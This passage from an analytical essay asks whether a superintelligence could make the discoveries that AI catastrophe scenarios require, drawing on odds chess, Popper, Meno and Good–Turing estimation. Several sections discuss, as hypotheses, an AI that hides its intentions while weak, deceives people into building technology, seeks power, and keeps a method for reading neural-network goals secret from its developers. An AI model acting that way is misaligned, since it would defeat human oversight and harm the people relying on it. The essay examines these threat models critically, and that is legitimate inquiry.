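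Whether a route exists is harder to judge, and some of Yudkowsky's other terms are relevant here. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot effectively imagine or search through its options. The agent is strongly uncontainable when its plans also rely on facts we don't know, as the air conditioner's blueprint would have in the tenth century. Whether a domain counts as rich, as defined in the *rich domain* entry, also depends partly on what we can rule out.

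Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* recognises that an agent may lack a route to its goal even when we cannot rule one out. It describes richness as the "key premise" behind cognitive uncontainability, using "richness" to mean that more computing power would improve on the best solution so far. The article also describes a problem that lacks richness. If the height of the ground represents the quality of each possible solution, the only good solution is a single peak in a perfectly flat valley, and nothing in the valley indicates which way the peak is. According to the article, an advanced agent might do no better than a human if the valley is too big to search completely.

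### Games that nobody can force a win in

Noughts and crosses is the simplest example of a game with no route to a forced win, since even a perfect player can only draw against an opponent who knows the basic strategy. Arbital accepts that Vingean uncertainty may not hold in domains this simple, because we may already know the best way to play.

Checkers (draughts) is a better test, because people cannot play it perfectly. It has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Researchers at the University of Alberta kept dozens of computers working on it almost continuously from 1989, and reported in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) pointed out that even the computer wins only if the human makes a mistake that leads to a lost position. So a program can be unbeatable at a game far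 too complicated for people to search, even though the game has no forced win for it to find.

Nobody has solved chess, but it may well be similar. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, published in December 2026, reports that the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, as do most correspondence games in which the players can use computers. It is easy to predict that Stockfish will win because its opponent is human. Against another top engine, a draw would usually be the better guess.

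Even a very strong engine can be wrong about whether it has a win. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine that learned by playing itself. Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position as essentially a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the attacker cannot break into. Stockfish shuffled its queen and rooks for dozens of moves and eventually sacrificed a rook, but the fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves. The columnist observes that humans can readily see that the fortress would hold, which Stockfish failed to detect.

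### Playing without a queen

In most of these games, the two sides start equal, but a superintelligence in conflict with humanity might start at a huge disadvantage, with no army or factories of its own. Chess players can study unequal starts through odds games, in which the stronger player begins without one or more pieces. A player missing a queen should lose to anyone who plays perfectly.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used handicap games to question the idea that a cleverer opponent is bound to win. On equal terms, titotal's chance of beating Stockfish 14 was in theory about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual values, titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30. If both sides lost all their bishops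 and knights, the score would be 27 to 18, which is a proportionally larger advantage and leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps. When Stockfish gave up only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row before getting a draw, and took about thirty more to get a win.

titotal concluded that there will always be some disadvantage that no intelligence can overcome. This is surely right, at least in chess. A player who has only a king cannot give checkmate. But the games with Stockfish are a poor guide to where the limit is. Stockfish looks for moves that work against the best replies. When it is a queen down, almost every move loses against the best replies, so it has little reason to choose the ones that a human would find most difficult.

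Several people outside the regular Leela project have since adapted its engine for playing at odds, and their versions do much better. Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, has played several matches against them. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura drew a match of very fast games at queen odds, lost at knight odds, and then lost again at rook odds, which surprised him. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slower games at rook odds, for which the organisers offered prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open challenge in which the engine gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* covers a match of slow games between Leela and Joel Benjamin, a former US champion.

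| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time per player | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 | The Spectator |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 17 players with ratings from 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 | Leela Chess Zero |
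| Queen (opponent without a knight) | Strong titled players, first 300 games | About 3 minutes | Leela scored over 86% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Benjamin won 4.5–3.5 | VnExpress |

For decades, people thought a master with an extra rook would obviously beat any computer in a slow game. In Jerusalem, the humans won five of 31 games. Every winner had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela won by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooked something. In the 2026 challenge, players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average. Only one of them, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished with a winning score. He won 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day.

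Time makes a big difference. When the organisers of the 2026 challenge allowed players an extra second for each move, the engine's results got worse by more than a hundred rating points. Practice may explain part of the drop, because most of the slower games came after the players had gained experience at the faster pace. The Jerusalem account puts the difference between blitz and slow games at rook odds at about 600 points. Benjamin, who had an hour and was 60 years old, won his first two games by getting closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a known weakness of engines. (The developers have made a major improvement to the odds engines since that match, and the Jerusalem account estimates that a player now needs a rating of about 2600 to hold Leela level at knight odds in slow games. Benjamin's was 2473.)

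Leaving the engine with fewer options also helps the weaker player. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, played Leela when it was missing both bishops and both knights, and won after several failed attempts. Towards the end, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check that each was safe. The reader concluded that superhuman search is much more powerful in a large space than in a small one.

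Skill can't produce a win in noughts and crosses against somebody who knows how to draw, and it couldn't get Stockfish into Leela's fortress. A defender therefore can't argue that a superintelligence would succeed at anything it tried just because it would be much better than we are. But most of the players in Jerusalem failed to win even though their positions should have been winning from the first move, so a sceptic can't assume that we would be safe because the system started from a hopeless position.

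### How far discovery resembles a game

Leela cannot force a win when it starts without a rook, so it wins at those odds only because its human opponents eventually make mistakes. An AI searching for a material that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure has no opponent whose mistakes it can exploit. If no such material exists, the AI won't find one, however patient or cunning it is. Kruel's nanotechnology scenario contains both kinds of problem. The AI has to trick fallible people into building the molecular assembler, and the odds games are a reason to take that part seriously. But it also needs a design that works, and physics may not allow one.

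Knowing which of two players is stronger is also less useful for predicting discoveries than for predicting chess results. Kasparov will probably beat Mr. G because he is the stronger player and they are playing each other. Suppose instead that a superintelligence and every human laboratory are racing to find a room-temperature superconductor. It would be sensible to bet that the superintelligence will find one first if anybody does, but possibly nobody will. To conclude that the superintelligence would make a particular discovery, we also need reason to think that the target exists and is reachable.

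Yudkowsky's driver knows the city and where the airport is, but a scientist looking for something that may not exist is more like a driver crossing unmapped country in the hope of finding an airport. According to VnExpress, Leela started with only the rules of chess and had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2024, or about a million a day. A computer could determine the result of every game with certainty. Mathematics is somewhat like this, because the rules are explicit and a computer can check a finished proof. A search for new materials is less like it, because nobody knows all the relevant rules and the searcher often has to make a sample and measure it.

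Defenders can reply that the real world offers many more ways to win than a game does. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some ways to win a real game of chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, or switching the pieces when they aren't looking. The *rich domain* entry ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than Go played strictly by the rules. This is a good point, and it suggests that the forecast is most reliable for broad goals. A given position may contain no checkmate, but there are many other ways to defeat a person. Similarly, it is easier to believe that a superintelligence would find some way to gain power than that it would find a working design for a molecular assembler. But a defender who relies on the broad goal is no longer claiming that the system would make any specific discovery, since it might succeed through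 persuasion, money and existing technology.

Outside games, people can mostly only guess how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome. *Advanced agent properties* says a superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving them a two-stone advantage. It then suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month starting from $1,000, or defeat the world's combined armed forces given a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Go players can test the first handicap, but nobody has tested anything like the other two. titotal thinks that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the cleverer side in a real conflict, but that an AI caught early could face all the world's militaries while still depending on humans for electricity. One of titotal's readers objected that a malevolent AI would not announce itself while it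 was weak, so catching it early would itself be a contest of intelligence.

The history of odds chess is a reason not to be too confident in any of these estimates. Chess players knew all the rules and had centuries of experience, but still badly misjudged how much an extra rook was worth against a strong enough engine.

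## What a mind can know about discoveries it has not made

Plato raised Kruel's question in *Meno*, a dialogue he wrote around 385 BC. Socrates says that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would know he had found it if he came across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma (80e) in which you can't look for what you know, because you already have it, or for what you don't know, because you don't know what to look for.

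People do learn things by looking, so Meno's dilemma must be wrong somewhere. Its mistake is to treat knowledge as all or nothing. Somebody who has lost their keys knows what the keys look like and only needs to find out where they are. But this example doesn't fully answer Meno's worry, because scientists and superintelligences often look for things they have never seen.

Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth and that inquiry is a way of remembering it. Few people now believe this, but his demonstration is more useful than the theory. He draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of sixteen, and then three feet, which gives nine. With a lot of prompting, he arrives at the correct answer, the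 diagonal of the original square.

The boy could not have described the answer at the start. He could not even have written it as a number of feet, because no whole number or fraction equals it. But he knew the new square had to have an area of eight square feet, and that was enough for him to reject sides of four feet and three feet and accept the diagonal.

### Popper and the wheel

The philosopher of science Karl Popper used a related observation against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It has five steps:

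1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the attempt to find laws of historical development fails.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who used the food supply and population trends of his day to predict mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

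Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a logical proof but said he had one, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying the proof shows that "no scientific predictor—whether a human scientist or a calculating machine" can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

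Popper meant the argument to cover machines, and it applies however intelligent they are. Suppose a superintelligence printed a list every evening of the theorems it would prove the next day. If the list included the proofs, the machine would already have proved the theorems. If it didn't, the theorems would be conjectures, and some might be false. A faster machine would reach each result sooner, but it still could not know the result before reaching it.

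A superintelligence can't predict its own discoveries before making them, even if it is completely deterministic. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish prediction from outside the universe from prediction within it. If the universe is deterministic, an outside observer could in principle predict everything that will happen, but this doesn't follow for a predictor that is part of the universe. Somebody with a faster computer could run a copy of the superintelligence and learn its discoveries early, but the copy would already have made those discoveries.

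The best-known illustration is the wheel, which Alasdair MacIntyre borrowed from Popper for *After Virtue*. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, a hub and some spokes, then realises that the prediction must be false because they have just invented the wheel. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, summarising the book, says that any attempt to predict the wheel would have been "to invent the wheel".

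MacIntyre applied this only to radically new concepts. Jules Verne predicted flying machines, but anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them. The same invention might therefore be radically new to one mind and a simple combination to another. A superintelligence with many more concepts than we have might easily foresee things that we could not describe. But there would presumably still be discoveries that neither it nor we could describe.

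The logician Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre also inferred from this that no program could ever pick out any of the open statements that mathematicians will prove within the next ten years. That inference goes too far, because Church's result, like Rice's theorem, only rules out a procedure that works in every case. A forecaster does not need such a procedure to name a few conjectures that mathematicians will probably settle soon.

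Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's own argument gets its conclusion from a definition. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so by definition we don't know any of it. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will not know the answers to some exam questions, because it is impossible to know the answer to a question you don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

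The objection is logically correct, but it makes little difference in practice. The article accepts that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount, and its author would bet on the same happening again. A different objection, which Mises Wire mentions and then leaves aside, matters more here. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people who didn't understand how to build a television could still predict that it would show pictures of distant events.

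### Deutsch and the forecasters

The physicist David Deutsch has given Popper's argument a more prominent place than Popper did. Deutsch holds that people reach new explanations by guessing, criticising their guesses and keeping those that survive, not by deriving them from data. Einstein did not calculate relativity from a set of examples, and Darwin did not derive the theory of evolution from measurements of beaks. If explanations arise this way, extending a trend in the data will not reveal the next one.

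One of Deutsch's admirers recently used this argument against AI forecasts in an online essay about *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes how AI might advance to superintelligence within a few years. The essay argues that future knowledge depends on conjectures nobody has made yet, so any projected path for science or technology is prophecy, however many statistics support it. On this view, forecasters who concede that their dates may be wrong still make the mistake of assuming that the discoveries will come.

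The essay needs to show that nobody in 2025 could forecast what later AI systems would be able to do, but this argument shows only that nobody could have written out every new idea those systems would depend on. For decades, the semiconductor industry predicted roughly how many transistors would fit on a chip, although the engineers who made the predictions could not have described all the manufacturing techniques that would be needed. The essay also ends with its own forecasts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer. These depend on future knowledge as much as anything in *AI 2027* does.

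Brett Hall, whose criticism of *AI 2027* the essay follows, went further and called all predictions involving people prophecies. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* objects to this using Popper's own principle that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, since an experiment can only refute a theory that predicts a result. Popper did not go as far as Hall. He said in his preface that his argument still allowed economic theories to be tested by predicting what would happen under certain conditions, and only ruled out predicting developments to the extent that new knowledge might influence them.

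Popper's argument supports the premise that we cannot foresee a superintelligence's discoveries, at least in detail. It doesn't otherwise help either Kruel or his opponents, because it applies equally to forecasts that future discoveries will make AI dangerous and forecasts that they won't.

### Looking for something that passes a test

The slave boy and the people who predicted television were doing much the same thing. They could not describe what they wanted in full, but they could state a test that it had to pass. Mathematical proof is the clearest case of this. Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Someone who has never seen a proof can still say what would count as one: a list of lines, each of which is a definition or follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule, ending with the claim. Here is one:

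1. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, where m and n are whole numbers. (Definition of "odd".)
2. Their sum is 2m + 2n + 2. (Algebra.)
3. That is equal to 2(m + n + 1). (Algebra.)
4. So the sum is twice a whole number, and is even. (Definition of "even".)

You can check a proof one line at a time without knowing where it is heading. If someone writes it in a formal language, a computer can check it too, and a programmer could have written the checking program before anyone had thought of the proof. In principle, the computer could also search for a proof by generating every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and running the checker on each. If a proof exists, this program will eventually print one and stop. It would be hopelessly slow for any interesting theorem, but it avoids both of the problems Meno raised, which were that a searcher would not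 know what to look for and would not recognise it on sight.

In his March 2012 post *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel cites Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than two. He points out that the theorem took almost four hundred years to prove and that the proof is over a hundred pages long. He is right that this shows how hard discovery can be, but it also shows that people can spend centuries searching for something they can describe only by what it has to prove. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, other mathematicians checked it and found a gap, which he repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help.

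The proof also depends on concepts that did not exist in Fermat's time. So a search can start with a fixed test and produce radically new concepts. The wheel could have been found this way too. A Stone Age person dragging stones could not have described a wheel, but could have told whether a new device made the stones easier to move.

Kruel partly accepts this. In the same post he allows that an AI with simple goals could solve "some well-defined narrow problems". His 2011 essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, had distinguished inventing improvements "within known conceptual bounds" from discovering unknown unknowns. He thinks a machine cannot do the second just by computing harder. He asks the reader to imagine a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer. Expecting this person to work out modern physics, Kruel says, means assuming that brute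 force could produce conceptual revolutions, when nothing in the space of possible solutions points the way to new ideas.

It is hard to say what test the Babylonian mathematician would have used. Babylonian astronomers wanted to predict eclipses, and a faster mind could have tried many methods and kept the one that best matched the records. But the records would not have led anyone to quantum mechanics. Physicists accepted that theory because it explained things no Babylonian had observed, such as the particular colours of light that hot gases give off. The mathematician could have looked for a theory that explained everything in the records, but many theories would do that, and most would be wrong about everything else.

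Even when a test exists, it may not pick out the revolutionary idea. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions in 1543, but his system did not predict their positions much better than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. An astronomer who cared only about accurate tables would have had little reason to switch. The strongest reasons came later, some of them from observations with the telescope, which had yet to be invented. Einstein had a better test for general relativity, because astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and he could check his theory against that figure. Conceptual revolutions evidently differ in how much of a test is available beforehand.

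Kruel also gives the example of Benoît Mandelbrot, a mathematician whose work on fractals, shapes that repeat their structure at smaller and smaller scales, later helped film-makers generate artificial landscapes. Kruel says nobody could have foreseen this when Mandelbrot began, and concludes that important discoveries depend on many people following routes that look useless. That may be true of many discoveries, but in this example people found a use for an idea after it had been developed. An AI that wants to seize power already has a purpose and needs only the ideas that serve it.

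Catastrophe scenarios usually specify what the discoveries in them must do, so Meno's paradox does not rule those discoveries out. One complication is that the description may be clear while the searcher lacks a concept needed to reach the discovery. In 1850, someone could have asked for a way to release enough energy from a few kilograms of metal to destroy a city. The test for success would have been clear, but a chemist who heated, dissolved and hammered one metal after another would have failed every time, with no sign of getting closer.

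A searcher may also be able to state a test without being able to carry it out. For example, a system that has only a computer cannot measure a superconductor's resistance. Testing a plan can also be risky. A program can check a million failed proofs and lose only time, but if an AI tries a bad plan to overthrow a government, people may find out and stop it from trying again. It would have to judge its plans using its own model of the world, which may lack an important fact. This is a serious limitation for plans that depend on new science, but much less serious for plans that depend on well-understood technology.

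### How an AI could trust its successor

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel also argues that an AI that intends to improve itself and take over has to conceal its plans, so its workings must be opaque to the people who built it. But the AI also has to understand those workings and predict what its improved versions will do, or it could not be sure that they would keep its values. Kruel asks why humans couldn't use the same methods to predict the first AI and, if humans can't predict it, how it could predict its successors.

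The usual answer relies on Vinge's principle, Yampolskiy's name for the claim that a lower intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. According to Arbital, which he quotes, an agent that designs another agent or modifies its own code therefore has to approve the new design "without knowing the other agent's exact future actions". So the AI in Kruel's dilemma needs to know something general about its successor's design, but does not need to predict what the successor will do.

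Engineers often show that a machine will give correct answers without knowing what those answers will be. The people who designed the first pocket calculators did not know which sums customers would enter, and could not have done most of them in their heads, but they could show that the calculator would add correctly. A circuit adds two numbers one column at a time, as children do on paper. If it handles every possible pair of digits properly in one column and passes the carry to the next, it will correctly add numbers of any length that fits, including ones nobody will ever enter. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who express a similar hope that inspecting a smarter agent's design may let us predict the consequences of running it even though we can't predict its actions.

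A calculator is a much easier case than a mind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into a difficulty with an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goals, and that wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the AI has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same system of logic, the AI has to prove that its own logic never proves anything false. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this. Under this theorem, a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only about statements it can already prove. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

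The AI could give each successor a slightly weaker logic than its own, though that would be a strange way to improve. It could also accept high confidence instead of certainty, as people do when they hire someone cleverer than themselves. So the theorem rules out one obvious way of being completely certain about a successor, but it does not stop an AI from building one.

Vinge's principle answers the claim that an AI would have to predict its successor's actions. Kruel's other question, why humans could not use the same methods on the AI, is harder to dismiss. Kruel expected that people would be able to read an AI's intentions, and wrote that "lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection". That now looks too optimistic. Current AI systems are neural networks, which contain billions of numbers set by training. Developers can look at every number and still not know what the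 system is aiming at.

But an AI of this kind does not automatically understand its own numbers, any more than people understand their own neurons. If it trained a stronger successor by the same methods, it would face much the same problem that its developers faced with it. It might decide not to build one, build one anyway and hope for the best, or first work out how to read a network's goals from its numbers. If it shared that method, or people found it independently, people could use it to inspect the AI, which is roughly what Kruel had in mind. But the AI might find the method first and keep it secret. The dilemma gives an AI a reason to be careful about improving itself, but does not show that it would be unable to do so safely.

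### Estimating how much is still unseen

A searcher that cannot predict what it will find next may still be able to estimate how likely it is to find something new. I. J. Good, who wrote the 1965 paper about an intelligence explosion, published a method for estimating this in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that your next observation will be of a type you have not seen before. If you have made N observations and n₁ types have appeared exactly once, that chance is about n₁/N. For example, suppose you catch 100 butterflies in a forest, and 12 species turn up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species you have not caught yet is about 12 in 100.

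You can use the butterflies you have caught to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new species. Suppose you pick one of the 100 butterflies at random and put it aside. Its species will be missing from the other 99 only if it was the sole example, as twelve of the 100 were. So there is a 12 per cent chance that it would be new to somebody who had seen only the rest. The next butterfly you catch will be in almost the same position, so the chance that its species will be new to you is about 12 per cent.

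Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied this kind of reasoning to Shakespeare in 1976, in a paper that asked how many words he knew. His surviving works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different ones, counting different forms of a word separately. Many appear only a few times:

| Times a word appears | Number of different words |
|---|---|
| Once | 14,376 |
| Twice | 4,343 |
| Three times | 2,292 |
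| Four times | 1,463 |
| Five times | 1,043 |

The Good–Turing estimate is 14,376 divided by 884,647, or about 1.6 per cent. In a newly discovered Shakespeare play, roughly one word in 62 near the beginning would be one he had not used in his known works.

A rough test of this became possible in 1985, when the scholar Gary Taylor announced that he had found a poem by Shakespeare in an Oxford library. The poem has 429 words, so by the estimate it should contain about seven that appear nowhere in Shakespeare's known works. Thisted and Efron counted nine, which is close enough. Many scholars doubt that Shakespeare wrote the poem, though, and the method can't settle that on its own because another poet might have used a similar number of unusual words.

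For a larger amount of new writing, the simple estimate is too high. If Shakespeare had written as much again, 1.6 per cent of the new text would be about 14,376 words, but some of them would be the same new word used twice. Good had worked out the correction with George Toulmin in 1956. If the new text is t times as long as the old, and n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of words that appear twice and three times, the expected number of new words is

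n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − n₄t⁴ + …

For a second body of work as long as the first, t is 1, and the sum begins 14,376 − 4,343 + 2,292 − 1,463. Efron and Thisted continued it and got 11,430 new words, with a standard error of about 178. So they could estimate quite precisely how many new words would appear in plays that do not exist, without being able to name any of them.

The formula becomes unreliable when t is much larger than 1. For a body of work ten times as long, it multiplies the number of words that appear five times by 100,000, and the number that appear six times by a million. Any of these counts could easily have been slightly different by chance, and the formula magnifies those differences until they are larger than the quantity being estimated. Efron and Thisted could still conclude that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words than he used. But they couldn't give an upper limit,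 because he might have known any number of words so rare that they would almost never appear.

In 2016, Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu established how far ahead this sort of prediction can go. They gave less weight to the formula's later terms, which introduces a small bias but prevents the wild swings. They proved that this version works for any population as long as t grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the number of observations already made, and that no other method can predict substantially further for every population.

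The logarithm is about 14 for a sample the size of Shakespeare's works, so a forecast might extend to roughly 14 times the existing text, depending on how much error one accepts. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, looking twice as far ahead, in multiples of the existing sample, would require squaring the number of observations, from about a million to about a trillion. A superintelligence could collect far more data than we can, but it could not overcome this limit by analysing the same data more cleverly. It could go further only if it knew something else about the population, such as a theory of how the types arise.

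The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has applied the method to fuzzing, in which engineers run a program on randomly generated inputs, often millions of them, to look for faults. Böhme treats each input as an observation and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. If a million inputs have produced ten behaviours that occurred only once, the chance that the next input will produce a new one is about ten in a million. A fault that nobody has seen is itself a new behaviour, so the same figure is a rough upper estimate of the chance that the next input will expose one. An engineer can use it to decide when to stop testing.

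So a superintelligence could, in a sense, know something about what it might discover. If it were generating chemical compounds and sorting them by crystal structure, it could use the number of structures that had turned up only once to estimate how often it would find new ones. If the estimate fell close to zero, it would know that this way of searching was nearly exhausted and could try another.

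But the estimate assumes that the next observation will come from the same source as the earlier ones, so it works best for a searcher that does not improve. Even in fuzzing, this assumption is often false, because many programs that generate inputs learn from what they have found and concentrate on promising inputs. Böhme and his colleagues have shown that this biases the estimate. A superintelligence would presumably learn much more from each result than these programs do, so its record from last month might be a poor guide to what it would find next month.

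The estimate also doesn't show whether a particular target is among the things still unseen. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the next compound will have a new structure, the chance that it will superconduct at room temperature could still be zero, however many new structures remain.

The method also cannot detect a kind of thing that the searcher's categories leave out. Efron and Thisted could estimate how many new words a lost play would contain, but not whether Shakespeare would have taken up the novel if he had lived longer. By 1890 chemists had analysed air for over a century and had found the same few gases in every sample. No gas had turned up just once, so a Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding another in the next sample would have been about zero. Yet nearly 1 per cent of every sample was argon, which hardly reacts with anything and which the chemists had been counting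 as nitrogen. Sorting more samples in the same way would never have revealed it. It was discovered because Lord Rayleigh noticed that nitrogen from the air was about half a per cent heavier than nitrogen from chemical compounds, and he and William Ramsay announced the new gas in 1894.

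## Whether intelligence can search better than luck

Rayleigh came across argon while measuring the densities of gases, without looking for a new element. Kruel thought that a lot of scientific progress depends on luck like this. His essays of 2011 and 2012 contain a rough theory of how discoveries happen. If the theory is right, a large increase in intelligence might produce only a few more discoveries.

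In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel complains that people treat intelligence as a "cornucopia" of novelty. He compares it to a searchlight for unknown unknowns. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away. Kruel argues that an intelligence explosion requires each increase in intelligence to extend the light's reach by more than the distance to the next discovery grows, and he sees no reason to assume this.

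Suppose an AI can reach discoveries up to 10 units away, and the nearest is 8 units away. It makes that discovery and improves itself enough to reach 12 units. If the next discovery is 11 units away, it can carry on. If the next one is 16 units away, it is stuck until it has a lucky accident. Kruel doesn't say what the units are or measure the gaps, but his main complaint is that his opponents haven't either.

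He accepts that intelligence has advantages over evolution, because it can think ahead, run experiments, copy other people's solutions and reach a better design even when every intermediate one would be worse than the original. But he thinks both evolution and intelligence rely on "dumb luck" for genuine novelty, and that noise in the human brain may even help by distracting people from what they were pursuing.

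*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* adds that unknown unknowns "are not signposted", and compares finding one to looking for a needle in a haystack. It argues that a society of people with different goals will be better at finding them than a single AI with one fixed goal, because somebody will want to treat rare diseases in kittens, and nobody can tell beforehand whether that will lead to anything useful. A footnote lists odd research that proved useful, including work on how algae move towards light, which led to a way of controlling brain cells with light. The list doesn't show how often such research succeeds, because it leaves out the odd research that failed.

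### Campbell's blind variation

One of Kruel's readers noticed that his view sounded like that of the American psychologist Donald Campbell, and called the idea "rather misleading". Campbell argued in 1960 that people gain new knowledge by producing variations, testing them and keeping the ones that work, a process he called blind variation and selective retention. His main reason, quoted in Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), is that anyone who goes beyond what they already know must do some "fumbling in the dark".

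A search is blind if a failed guess gives no clue about what to try next, even if the guesses aren't random. Cziko gives the example of a thief who has to guess the four-digit number of a stolen bank card. The thief can try all 10,000 possibilities in order, which is blind but not random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he equated the two for years, although Campbell never did. Kruel's phrase "dumb luck" blurs the same distinction.

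Simonton now defines creativity with a formula. An idea gets three scores between 0 and 1: *p* for how likely it was to occur to its creator straight away, *u* for how useful it turned out to be, and *v* for how much the creator knew beforehand about its usefulness. Its creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

For example, an idea that is unusual (p = 0.1), useful (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) has a creativity of about 0.41. If the creator had known for certain that the idea would work, v would be 1 and the creativity would be zero. So highly creative ideas have to be blind, but only because of how Simonton defines creativity. He acknowledges that this makes the theory look like a tautology, but argues that it still makes predictions that could fail.

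The definition also shows why Campbell's theory supports Kruel's argument less than it might seem to. An AI looking for a room-temperature superconductor needs a high *u* but not a low *v*. It would do better if it could calculate beforehand that the material would work. The material would still superconduct, even though the result would not count as creative under Simonton's formula.

Defenders of Campbell accept that people often have a good idea of what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation* explains that people remember the results of earlier trial and error and use them to guide later attempts. That may well be true, but a superintelligence would inherit the results of everyone's earlier trials, including all the published ones. It would need luck only for questions those results don't settle.

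### When the space has signposts

One of Kruel's readers did not accept that innovation is random noise, and thought that much of it is engineering, in which people analyse known physical laws to work out what will function. The reader granted that some foundational steps, such as the adoption of the scientific method, seem to have been lucky.

Another reader gave the example of the digits of pi. A patient person can reach the ten-billionth digit by working out all the earlier ones, but an intelligent person would look for a faster method. In 1995, David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe presented a formula that gives any digit of pi in base 16 without the digits before it. The formula skips billions of steps, as the reader would expect, but they found it by guessing its general form and having a computer search for the right numbers to put in it, which is closer to what Campbell described.

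How much a searcher can skip depends on the search space, and Cziko compares four kinds. The thief with the bank card faces a problem with one solution and no clues. A farmer who wants to know how much fertiliser gives the best crop has a much easier problem, because each trial shows whether to use more or less. In the third kind, a low dose of a drug lowers blood pressure slightly, a medium dose does very little and a high dose works best, so a doctor who makes only small changes will settle on the low dose. Many real problems are of the fourth kind, with many peaks of different heights, and combining parts of the best solutions found so far can help. Kruel's claim about signposts is therefore true of some searches, such as the thief's, but not of others, such as the farmer's.

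In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. (Simonton compares this "No Free Lunch" result to the fact that no single way of generating ideas always works.) The result seems to support Kruel more generally, but it does not follow that intelligence cannot beat luck. In the vast majority of possible problems, the quality of one candidate has nothing to do with the quality of similar ones, while the physical world is usually more orderly. For example, two alloys with almost the same composition tend to have similar melting points. A searcher that relies on this order will do badly on disorderly problems, but it may seldom meet them.

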